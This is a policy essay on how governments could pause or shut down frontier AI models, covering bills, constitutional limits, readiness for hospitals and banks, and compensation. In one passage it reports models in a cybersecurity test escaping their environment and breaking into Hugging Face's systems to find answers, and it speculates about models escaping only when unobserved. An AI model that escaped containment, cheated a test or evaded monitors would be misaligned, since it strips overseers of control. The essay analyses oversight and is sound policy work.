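In June, Amazon's researchers found prompts that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. As far as anyone has reported, the model did not resist a shutdown, hide anything from its monitors or cause mass harm. The goal belonged to the person writing the prompts, though an official could argue that a jailbroken model is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. The bill also covers a model altering its own safety restrictions, but here people got around them. And the researchers were probably doing structured testing, which the bill excludes. A Secretary who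 wanted to withdraw Fable 5 in June would therefore have had a weak case under this bill, but the bill would not have stopped the Commerce Department from using export controls again.

The Hugging Face breach began in an OpenAI test of models' cybersecurity skills. The models left their restricted environment, reached the internet and got into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its models' involvement on 21 July. Virtualization Review (2026) points out that the posted draft of the bill is dated 13 July, so its definitions predate both announcements.

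It is unclear whether this was a covered incident, because the bill excludes red-teaming and "other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which another company's live servers clearly are not. But it does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could say that the whole episode happened during an evaluation. Broadband Breakfast raises a second difficulty. The bill is about systems that companies offer to others, and according to Roll Call, OpenAI had not released the model.

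The exclusion has a good purpose. Testers provoke models into misbehaving to find out what they might do, and companies would test less if every provoked failure could lead to a shutdown. A narrower exclusion would keep that protection but cover only what happens inside the test environment, so an incident would count once it affected anyone else's systems. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, has pressed for containment language in another bill, the FRONTIER Act, for the same reason (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Requiring developers to report escapes would put useful pressure on them, though some commentators warn that a developer could reduce the number of reports either by training models that don't try to escape or by training models that try only when nobody is watching.

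### A power to halt is not a promise to halt

The Kill Switch Act would let the government act only after the Secretary determines that an incident "has occurred", which could be too late if the incident involves a biological weapon. Brad Carson, whose advocacy group supports the bill, describes it more broadly, as letting the government act when a deployed model poses a credible risk of catastrophe.

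The bill also does little to restrict development. None of the actions it lists would stop a training run, and a company could probably keep using an unreleased model to build a better one.

Under the bill, the Secretary "may" order a halt but would never have to. If hospitals and federal agencies relied on a model, the Secretary's easiest course would be to find that no covered incident had occurred, which is the flood-plain problem again, and the bill provides no way to appeal that finding. To bind the government as well as the company, Congress would have to require at least a minimum response to certain incidents, such as a short suspension, and require the Secretary to publish reasons for ending it early.

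### Other ways to write the law

Other proposals and existing laws differ in what they can stop and in who has to be convinced.

| Measure | What sets it off | Who decides | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident has occurred | The Secretary of Homeland Security, with court review afterwards | A model in service |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | A foreseeable and imminent catastrophe | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Release or use of a model, for 45 days |
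| Amodei's waiting period | A frontier model finishes training | Nobody, since it is automatic | Use of the model to improve its successors, for 60 to 90 days |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A system is superintelligent or has a listed "precursor" trait | Congress, when it writes the list | Development |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The Commission considers a restriction necessary | The European Commission | Supply of the model in the EU |
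| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | An incident that the developer must report | The developer, in the first instance | Nothing |

Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a government power to block or reverse a model's release, similar to the aviation regulator's powers over aircraft. He published it on 10 June, two days before the government took his company's models offline. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model if it judged from the tests that the risks were unacceptable. Quartz reported that fines would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations. This would address the weakness of a flat fine of $20m a day.

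The draft bill that Anthropic later circulated in Congress was much narrower. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes the text that Politico published on 16 October. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1bn in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Automated research, the fourth risk in the June essay, was no longer a ground for blocking. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, adds that an order would last 45 days and that the draft used a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations. At the rough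 prices above, that is far lower than the Kill Switch Act's $100m threshold.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented what the company had been advocating since June. The change from "unacceptable" to "imminent" is hard to reconcile with that claim. A model that could coach someone through making a weapon might be unacceptably dangerous for months before anybody could show that an attack was imminent. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The bar on other agencies supports this, since it would presumably have ruled out the June order. This was surely part of the bar's appeal to Anthropic, but the bar would also have protected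 every other developer from improvised orders.

Critics also objected that the draft's evaluators would need no licence and could take payment from the companies they assessed. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. According to 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026), Amodei conceded on 7 December that the draft would have overridden too many state laws and that Anthropic should not have presented it as something resembling a finished bill. He said the company would support laws letting the government block models on safety grounds.

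Amodei's November outline covers more of the development process. According to Constantin's *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026), companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. They would also have to wait before using a new model to help improve later ones. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for all companies, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

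A legal waiting period would slow research more the faster AI was improving itself. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 180 days, and each model lets research go 1.2 times as fast as the previous one did. If the company had to wait 90 days before using each new model, it would work at the old speed for half the cycle and get 1.1 units of research done instead of 1.2, a loss of about 8%. If each model doubled the speed of research, the company would get 1.5 units done instead of 2, a loss of 25%. The wait would apply without anyone having to prove that a model is dangerous or an official having to decide when to impose it. But Congress would have to define a new model carefully, or companies could replace big releases with many small updates and argue that none of them triggered the wait.

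The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both superintelligent systems and systems with certain precursor traits. Critics think existing models already have some of those traits, as the title of Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) indicates. If so, the trigger would be met on the day the law took effect, and the bill is closer to an immediate pause than a conditional one. The bill has not become law. In November Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress.

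Article 93 of the EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it, without waiting for an incident. Before making a request, the Commission can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company and make any promises the company offers legally binding. This resembles the repair period that Maldonado wanted in June. A company that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a company with $50bn in annual sales, that is $1.5bn, equal to 75 days of the maximum fine under the Kill Switch Act. The power covers only the European market, though, so a company could withdraw a model there and keep training and selling it elsewhere.

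US states have gone furthest in requiring information. Amodei describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as transparency laws. They make large developers publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, and Illinois will also require annual outside audits from 2028. Lawfare notes that the California and New York laws have a threshold of $500m in annual revenue, the same as in the Kill Switch Act, although start-ups dispute that this spares them the burden. None of the three state laws gives officials a clear power to order a model shut down.

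States might want to add one, so the fight over federal preemption matters for pauses. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from adding obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. According to a November summary from Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, stricter state laws would stay in force, but Broadband Breakfast found no matching bill text. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits over the harm they cause.

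### Who has to prove what, and for how long

Under the Kill Switch Act the government halts the model first and the company argues afterwards, while under Anthropic's draft the company argues first. Halting first makes sense when the halt is cheap, and hearing the company first makes sense when it is expensive. Suppose that switching a model off for a week costs $1bn and that the feared harm is $1,000bn. The halt is worth it if there is more than a 0.1% chance that the model would cause the harm that week, whereas the $60bn halt in the earlier example needed a chance above 6%. Officials could reasonably order the week-long halt on thin evidence, but should need much more evidence for the $60bn one.

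A law could therefore let the Secretary order a halt of a week or two, then require the government to convince a court for any extension, with a heavier burden of proof each time. Neither bill does both. The Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for an order, so a halt could continue because nobody in government wanted the responsibility of ending it. But a fixed expiry could let a dangerous model return because time ran out. METR's review of Anthropic's models came out 16 weeks after the date it covered, so a 45-day order might well expire before anyone knew whether the model was safe.

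It is harder to decide how much discretion to leave officials. Any numerical threshold is somewhat arbitrary. LawAI compares choosing one to setting a speed limit at 65 miles per hour rather than 66, but still considers thresholds necessary. A developer can check in advance whether it has crossed a threshold, and a court can check whether an official applied it fairly. The $100m damage test allows both checks, but the loss-of-control test is too vague for them. Almost any odd behaviour could meet it, so an administration could use it against a company it disliked.

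That danger is plausible, because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon when the Commerce Department acted in June. In his June proposal, Amodei asks for protection against political favouritism but doesn't specify any. The Kill Switch Act requires consultation, but the president appoints all three officials involved. The Secretary must report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline and exempts the non-public information that companies submit from disclosure laws. Outsiders could therefore know as little as they did in June. Publishing a short technical finding with every order, with dangerous details removed, would make abuse harder to hide. It would also help outsiders notice when a favoured company had escaped an order that a rival received for the same behaviour.

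### Constitutional limits

Mark and Scher (2025), in *GOVERNING AI R&D*, examine how US courts might treat laws that restrict AI. They conclude that such laws are possible, but that under the major questions doctrine an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of great economic or political importance. The Kill Switch Act would explicitly give that permission for shutdowns, so it would provide a much stronger legal basis than the June letter. A court might be less tolerant if the Secretary used the annual update of definitions to cover kinds of AI work that Congress had not mentioned, such as training runs. Congress must also give an agency some principle to guide its choices, and the bill's list of incidents and factors probably does so. Mark and Scher worry more that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for AI.

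How the First Amendment's protection of speech would apply is less settled. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged export licensing rules that kept him from publishing an encryption program. A federal court agreed that his source code was speech, but an appeals court distinguished it from object code, which instructs a machine, and the case never produced a binding precedent. Mark and Scher infer that the Constitution probably protects the algorithms behind a model and what people write with its help, but not the weights. They think requiring government approval for models would survive a challenge. Classifying AI research as secret would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

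A shutdown order targets what a model can do, not anyone's opinions, which would help the government defend it against a free-speech challenge. But the order would also interrupt a lot of lawful writing, so disabling one dangerous capability would be easier to justify than shutting down the whole model. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. Anthropic's draft would satisfy that rule, but the Kill Switch Act would not, because it leaves it to the company to sue. Courts may well decide that the rule doesn't apply to a safety order, but Congress could avoid the question by requiring the government to go to court within days.

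Due process is a smaller obstacle. In a real emergency, the government can act first and hold a hearing afterwards. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize and destroy poultry that inspectors thought was rotten, because the owner could sue later. Mark and Scher consider the due process risk of an approval system negligible, provided the law makes clear what a developer is entitled to and from when. Whether the company can claim compensation is a separate question. The weakest point in the Kill Switch Act is that the official who gave the order also hears the first appeal and can reject it by not responding. If the order ended when the official didn't respond, the company would be sure of an answer within a week, but a possibly dangerous model would go back into service if the Secretary missed the deadline.

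## Can AI be switched off without breaking what relies on it?

An official with clear legal power to shut down an AI model may still not use that power if hospitals and banks can't work without the model. Pause readiness means the plans, backups and drills that let users keep working when a model is withdrawn. Much of it is ordinary planning for computer failures. But a pause can last for weeks, because its end depends on somebody's decision rather than a repair, and it may also make the backup unavailable.

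Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that leaders are more likely to authorise an emergency shutdown if they know the harm it causes will be manageable. He is discussing drastic measures such as cutting power or networks, and he supports the claim with reasoning rather than data. The same reasoning applies to withdrawing a single model, because making a halt less damaging reduces the penalty needed to make someone carry it out.

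### Training can stop while services carry on

A hospital that uses AI to draft discharge letters could keep doing so if the developer stopped training its next model, but would have to stop the day the developer withdrew the current one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rely on this difference in proposing an international agreement that would halt dangerous advances in AI but preserve access to current applications they consider safe.

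Drafters can keep the two kinds of pause separate by specifying that a bad test result on an unfinished model stops work on that model but leaves older ones in service. The commitment should also allow training for repairs. Fable 5 came back in July only after Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which a ban on all training would have prevented.

Users can help by keeping new models out of essential services for the first few months. The two models withdrawn in June had been available for three days, so a hospital with such a rule would not have lost any essential service. But a pause on training does not stop a dangerous model that is already in wide use.

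### How a hospital could get ready

Suppose a hospital uses one AI model to check prescriptions, sort scans by urgency, answer calls about appointments and draft letters. To prepare for a shutdown, the hospital would first list these uses, including any hidden inside other suppliers' software. It would then rank them by how long each could continue without the model, which might be minutes for prescription checks, a few hours for scans, a day for calls and a week for letters.

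Each service then needs a fallback. Pharmacists could check prescriptions, radiographers could sort scans, and an older model could draft letters. Swapping one model for another is harder than moving a program to a spare computer. *The AI Decision Brief*, a newsletter for technology managers, points out that a program is supposed to behave exactly as before on the spare computer, but a replacement model may not. It may rank the same scans differently, for example, so the hospital has to test it on its own cases beforehand.

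The hospital also has to rehearse, perhaps by disconnecting the model for one quiet shift and measuring how much work gets done. Few organisations seem ready for this. *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026), published two days before the June shutdown, takes its findings from a study by the information company Wolters Kluwer. A bank with no way to stop its own model has probably never practised working without it. The shutdown did prompt some planning. In IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?*, a security executive said that many people were now planning better than ever, though his firm has an interest in saying so.

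The last step is to agree rules for notice and exemptions, which the hospital can't do alone. The amount of notice should depend on the danger. Officials might allow two days if a jailbreak gives a little help to skilled hackers, but none if a model is copying itself to other computers. Exemptions make sense when the danger is misuse, because a government can check who the users are. They make much less sense when the model itself might commit sabotage, since a hospital would then be one of the worst places to leave it running. An exempt hospital also has less reason to prepare, so an exemption could expire after a month, or go only to hospitals that have passed a drill.

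### What real interruptions show

A series of technology outages in November 2026 gave many organisations unplanned practice at working without services they rely on. Neither the companies nor the government found evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its own. McMillan (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel* that the Microsoft outage stopped more than 450 million people from sending or receiving email. It also interrupted Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, according to Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. A company that had planned to hand Copilot's work to staff would have found them without email. A fallback therefore shouldn't depend on the supplier whose service it is meant to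 replace.

Restarting can also go wrong. The director of national intelligence said that the National Security Agency's network went down because some systems did "not come back up" after security patching. A drill should therefore include switching the model back on. Disruption can outlast the fault that caused it. A malfunction in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights across the country for just over four hours, but airlines were still recovering afterwards.

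An outage in July 2024 shows what such delays can cost. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. The insurer Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft lost $5.4bn directly, including about $1.9bn in health care. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its cost at $500m. It recovered more slowly than other airlines, partly because its crew-scheduling system took days to catch up.

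These losses are only a rough guide to the cost of a pause. Withdrawing an AI model leaves computers working, so an hour without it probably costs less than an hour of the CrowdStrike outage. But people can work late to cover for a broken system for a day or two, not for a month.

### How staff cover shrinks

Staff are the fallback that no supplier can withdraw, but they may no longer be there when they are needed. In an invented example, a hospital's AI takes over 1,000 tasks a day from 50 people who each did 20. At first all 50 still work there in other roles and could take the tasks back. Each year the hospital loses a fifth of them without replacing them, and those who remain get 10% slower at the tasks they no longer practise. After t years, the remaining staff can cover a fraction 0.8ᵗ × 0.9ᵗ = 0.72ᵗ of the tasks.

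| Years since AI took over | Trained staff left | Tasks each can do in a day | Share of AI's tasks they can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 20 | 100% |
| 1 | 40 | 18 | 72% |
| 3 | about 26 | 14.6 | 37% |
| 5 | about 16 | 11.8 | 19% |

If 40% of the tasks are urgent, the hospital can get through a halt in the first two years by putting off everything else. By the third year, it can't do all the urgent work. Although the AI has not changed, a two-week pause that would earlier have been a nuisance now endangers patients.

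Drills slow this decline. If regular practice keeps people at 18 tasks a day, 23 of them can cover the 400 urgent tasks. Without practice, the hospital would need 34 people by the fifth year. Practising one working day in ten would take up the time of about two staff but reduce the number needed by 11. An older model that could do 70% of the tasks would help even more, since the 16 remaining staff would bring the share of tasks covered to 89%. That figure is probably optimistic, because the tasks left for people would tend to be the hardest.

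There is evidence for this loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found precancerous growths 28% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may explain part of the drop, but a decline of about a fifth is larger than the yearly 10% in the illustration.

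### What governments have prepared

Most government and research work on AI emergencies concerns loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human oversight. In four exercises that began in spring 2025, RAND had about 50 current and former officials and analysts play the president's national security advisers. In the scenario, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and a week later the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out.

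In all four exercises, the players asked how to shut down the riskiest systems without shutting down everything. They wanted a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug, and started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors because they had nothing better. They also wanted estimates of the economic and social side effects. They lacked the list and ranking that the hospital started with. Each exercise lasted two hours and RAND chose the scenario, so the results show what officials would ask for in a crisis, but not how well a real shutdown would go.

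An earlier RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), also found a gap on the developers' side, with no clear threshold at which an incident should set off an emergency response. It recommends that developers write down their escalation procedures and practise them regularly.

China has gone further, at least in its official documents. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), the authorities class AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and in September 2025 a national standards committee issued an emergency guide for generative AI services. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament in February 2026 that Britain's AI risk register includes loss of control. But when an MP asked which mechanisms coordinate preparations across government, the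 reply described research programmes but no mechanism. In *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Whittaker quotes the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, as saying that the government lacks "the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis".

Separate plans can also clash, for example if every hospital in a region names the same backup supplier. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes a public registry to catch such problems. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for what they would do in given scenarios, and a public authority would look for gaps and overlaps. Those filing plans might also post bonds that they would forfeit if they failed to act when a trigger they had declared was met.

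Mengesha also explains that few organisations will prepare unprompted, because they would be paying for standby capacity whose benefits are spread across society. The hospital in the illustration would have to keep 23 people trained for a halt that might never come, partly so that a government could act against a danger to everyone.

### The duty to plan an exit

European financial firms already have to do much of this. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation, has applied since 17 January 2025, as Regulation Tomorrow (2023) noted. A bank that rents an AI model over the internet would presumably fall under its rules on technology suppliers. The text published by the Council of the EU follows nearly the same sequence as the hospital's plan:

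- **List.** Firms keep a register of all their technology contracts and mark the ones that support critical or important functions.
- **Check for dependence.** Before signing such a contract, they consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether they already rely on it for other important services.
- **Name a fallback.** They identify alternatives and plan how to move the work to another supplier or bring it in-house.
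- **Rehearse.** They must document their exit plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically.

DORA also requires contracts for critical services to include a transition period in which the old supplier keeps serving the customer. This works well if the two disagree over price, but it would not help if a government ordered the service to shut down. In June Anthropic's two models went offline within hours, and no contract could have obliged the company to keep serving foreign banks. A bank therefore needs a plan for losing a supplier within hours as well as one for leaving over several months.

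UK regulators have moved more slowly. According to A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee report expresses concern over current approach to AI*, more than 75% of UK financial firms use AI, and in January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee asked regulators to run stress tests specific to AI. The committee also wanted the Treasury to place major AI and cloud suppliers under direct supervision by the end of the year. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names the first four as Oracle and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among them. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026) reports that the committee welcomed the choice but said that specific AI firms might need to be added.

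A framework for bank examiners from the OCC (2026), the US supervisor of national banks, has sections on suppliers, operational resilience and testing. None of these financial rules cover hospitals, schools or government offices, although some of them could do more harm by stopping suddenly than a bank would.

### When the backup disappears too

A second supplier protects a user only if the pause does not also apply to that supplier. Pivot Point Security (2026), a consultancy, warns that the regulatory pressure that forces one frontier model offline can also force its closest competitor offline. It advises keeping at least one fallback that nobody outside the organisation can revoke.

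| Fallback | If one model goes | If one supplier's models all go | If every frontier model goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same supplier | Works | Fails | Works, if the pause spares older models |
| Rival's frontier model | Works, if the rival has room | Works, if the rival has room | Fails |
| Open-weight model on the user's own machines | Works | Works | Keeps running, though using it may be illegal |
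| Trained staff | Work for as long as there are enough of them | The same | The same |

Rival suppliers' spare capacity would limit how many customers could switch, because they would all need to switch at once. Suppose the withdrawn supplier handled 40% of a country's AI work and its rivals could each take on a fifth more work. The rivals handle 60%, so they could absorb another 12 percentage points, less than a third of the displaced work. Someone would have to decide, preferably before the pause, which customers to move first, such as hospitals or advertising agencies.

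Open-weight models can keep working for their users during a pause, which makes the pause harder for a government to enforce. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes companies adopting Chinese open-weight models such as GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.7, which it says have abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos and can run on a user's own computers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. A government could ban businesses from using the models and press websites to stop offering downloads. Hospitals would probably obey a ban that criminals would ignore, so the pause would disrupt the users who posed the least danger.

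A user who wants a fallback that no government can switch off therefore has a reason to choose an open-weight model, the kind that makes a pause hardest to enforce. A weaker open-weight model would avoid most of this conflict. It could still draft letters and sort calls during a pause on frontier models, and it would matter less that nobody could recall it. But open-weight models may not stay weaker. Sytsma (2026) argues in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that once a developer has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall and more people have reason to acquire it. Withdrawing a frontier model may then keep its capabilities out of use only until an open-weight model catches up.

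### Whether readiness makes reliance worse

People who feel protected may take more risks, as families do when they build houses behind a new levee. The consultancy EY presents a similar effect as a benefit, saying that good controls create the confidence to deploy more capable AI "in increasingly consequential settings". Suppose backups halve the damage a halt does to each service, so that the earlier $60bn halt would cost $30bn. If hospitals and banks then felt safe enough to use AI for twice as many services, a halt would cost $60bn again. With three times as many, it would cost $90bn, and the preparations would have made a pause harder.

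The extra services would also bring benefits. Organisations don't seem to be waiting for backups before they adopt AI. Most UK financial firms use it, and most banks in the Wolters Kluwer study could not switch off their models. These are different groups of firms, but the findings suggest that discouraging preparation would do little to limit reliance. Backups are useful even without a pause. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects AI accidents to be normal and argues that even a modest advantage in resilience could grow into a decisive competitive edge.

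An untested plan is the most likely to do harm, because it gives managers confidence without a working fallback. Regulators could reduce that risk by using the results of shutdown drills to limit how much work AI takes on. If a hospital's staff and older model covered 60% of the urgent work in its last drill, the hospital would have to raise that figure before handing more urgent work to AI. The rule would slow adoption in the services where a pause would hurt most, and short-staffed hospitals would surely object that patients were waiting longer because of a shutdown that might never happen.

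## Who bears the losses of a pause, and should payment be agreed in advance?

Backups can keep hospitals and banks running through a pause, but they don't protect people who have invested in building AI. Those investors have good reason to oppose a pause or lobby to end it early. They might oppose it less if they were promised compensation for part of their losses. Few AI proposals offer this, and US law would probably leave investors to bear most of the losses themselves.

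### Who loses what

| Who loses | Bills that keep coming | Income that stops |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Salaries, computer rental, interest | Sales of the delayed or withdrawn model |
| Owners of chips and data centres | Loan payments, power contracts, chips that age while idle | Rent from developers |
| Chip makers | Factories and materials for cancelled orders | Chip sales |
| Lenders | Their own borrowing costs | Repayments, if borrowers default |
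| Business customers | Replacement models or extra staff | Sales that depended on a withdrawn model |
| Workers | Household bills | Wages, bonuses and the value of their shares |

A scheme that paid in full for both idle capital and lost earnings could pay for the same loss twice. Suppose a company writes off a $40bn computing cluster evenly over five years, or $4bn every six months. If a six-month halt loses it $7bn of revenue but saves $1bn of electricity and maintenance, the company is $6bn worse off. Of that, $4bn would have covered the cluster's depreciation and $2bn would have been profit. Paying $4bn for the idle cluster and another $6bn for lost earnings would cover the depreciation twice.

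The owner would lose less if it could rent the chips out to run existing models during a halt on training. If that brought in $3bn after running costs, the owner would lose $3bn instead of $6bn. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that if inspectors could not be sure what chips were doing, governments might have to power them off, which would make a halt much more expensive.

Developers would probably bear only a small part of the losses from a pause. Bayesian Investor (2026), a blogger concerned about his own shares, modelled a two-year international pause beginning in 2028. In his main scenario, the leading AI developers lose 69% of their market value, the largest percentage loss of any group, but this is only $2.1 trillion of the $20 trillion total. Chip makers lose $4.5 trillion and the big cloud companies $7.5 trillion. Companies outside AI lose 12% of their value at first but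 recover almost completely within a year.

The length of the pause makes little difference in this model. US shares fall by 27.5% if it lasts one year and by 29.6% if it lasts four, presumably because the model also assumes that regulation will halve the speed of AI progress after the pause, and investors mark shares down for that immediately. Payments for idle months would therefore cover little of the fall. The dollar figures are probably too high, since investors in the model expect economic growth to reach 30% a year by 2040 if nobody pauses.

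### What US law would already pay

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. It almost always owes payment when it physically seizes something. In 2015 the Supreme Court applied this rule to raisins that farmers had to set aside for the government. The government would also have to pay for any AI chips it seized. Legal scholar Ilya Somin argues in Reason (2026) that Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to make AI companies hand over stock would violate the clause.

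A pause only stops owners from using their property, and courts treat that as regulation. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains that courts first ask whether a rule eliminates "all economically beneficial use" of the property. If it does, the government normally has to pay the owner, although judges disagree about whether this applies to property other than land. A halt on training would rarely eliminate all such use, because the chips could still run older models.

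Otherwise, courts weigh three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978): how much value the owner lost, whether the rule upset reasonable expectations the owner had relied on when investing, and the "character" of the government's action. Musser writes that the meaning of this last factor is often mysterious. In that case, New York had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower above it. The Court held that the city owed nothing, partly because the owner could go on using the station as before. An AI developer that could still sell its current models during a pause would be in a similar position.

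*Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) is the main case on temporary halts. A planning agency had stopped most building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it planned how to protect the lake, and landowners said they had lost all use of their land during that time. The Court refused to treat a moratorium as an automatic taking and told judges to apply the *Penn Central* factors, though it suggested that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special scepticism. A six-month pause on AI would probably survive this test. A longer one is harder to predict because chips, unlike land, become less useful while idle. A cluster with a five-year life would lose more than half its value in 32 months.

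Open-ended pauses are even more exposed to claims for compensation. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, describes a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has clear rules. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, also from his office, describes a bill that would put a moratorium on AI data centres until strong national safeguards are in place. Either condition could take months or years to meet. The data-centre bill is closer to *Tahoe-Sierra* because it restricts what people can build on their land.

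The US government has previously shut down most of an industry without compensating the owners. In 1942 it ordered nonessential gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could go to more useful war work. The owners sued, and in 1958 the Supreme Court held that the government owed them nothing, because it had never taken over the mines.

AI companies would have an argument that the mine owners lacked. Much of a developer's value lies in trade secrets such as model weights, and the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property since 1984. But Musser is mainly concerned with laws that make companies publish their secrets, which destroys them. A pause would leave the weights secret, though they might be out of date by the time it ended. The government could also rely on an exception for emergencies, and a court would then have to decide whether a bad test result counts as an emergency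 when it hasn't yet led to harm.

Customers have weaker claims than developers. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output, and a company with a contract to buy some of that steel at a low price asked for compensation. The Supreme Court refused in 1923, ruling that the government had frustrated the contract without taking it. A business like Legion, which sued in June over losing Fable 5, would face the same difficulty if it sought compensation under the Takings Clause.

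Congress has two legal reasons to settle payment early. First, a company that buys chips after Congress has passed a pause law can hardly say that the pause upset its expectations, although the Supreme Court held in 2001 that such timing does not automatically defeat a claim. Second, a payment procedure helps a pause law survive a court challenge. Musser notes that an appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law on tobacco ingredients because it gave companies no way to claim compensation, whereas the Supreme Court accepted a federal pesticide law that sent such claims to arbitration first.

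### Claims by foreign investors

Many investment treaties let a company bring a claim against a foreign government before an arbitration panel. After Germany sped up its exit from nuclear power in 2011, the Swedish utility Vattenfall brought such a claim for more than €4bn. Germany settled in 2021, agreeing to pay Vattenfall and three other utilities about €2.4bn in a deal that also ended cases in German courts. The tobacco company Philip Morris brought a claim against Uruguay over its strict rules on cigarette packets, but the panel rejected it in 2016, accepting that a state may regulate to protect public health.

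An AI pause could resemble either case. A government that stopped all developers for a documented safety reason would be fairly well placed to defend itself against claims, while one that stopped a single foreign company and spared a domestic rival would not. An investor can claim only if its home country has a suitable treaty with the country that ordered the pause, so the owners of two identical data centres in the same country could have different rights.

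### What a scheme could pay for

The simplest scheme would be for the government to buy the hardware. It would have to fix the price in advance or tie it to the price before the pause, because chips would be worth much less once nobody could train on them. It would cost less to pay owners a set rate for each chip they left idle, as Britain pays wind farms to switch off when the grid can't carry their power, but the government would need a way to check that the chips were idle.

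Insuring developers against a pause would require a new kind of policy. Ordinary business interruption insurance usually requires physical damage, and US courts rejected most claims over pandemic closures for that reason. An insurer could instead pay a fixed sum whenever a named regulator ordered a pause. But a pause would hit all its AI clients at once, and insurers rely on their clients' losses coming at different times. A developer with influence over the trigger might also find reasons to declare a pause when its training run was going badly. An insured developer would, however, have less reason to hide a dangerous test result.

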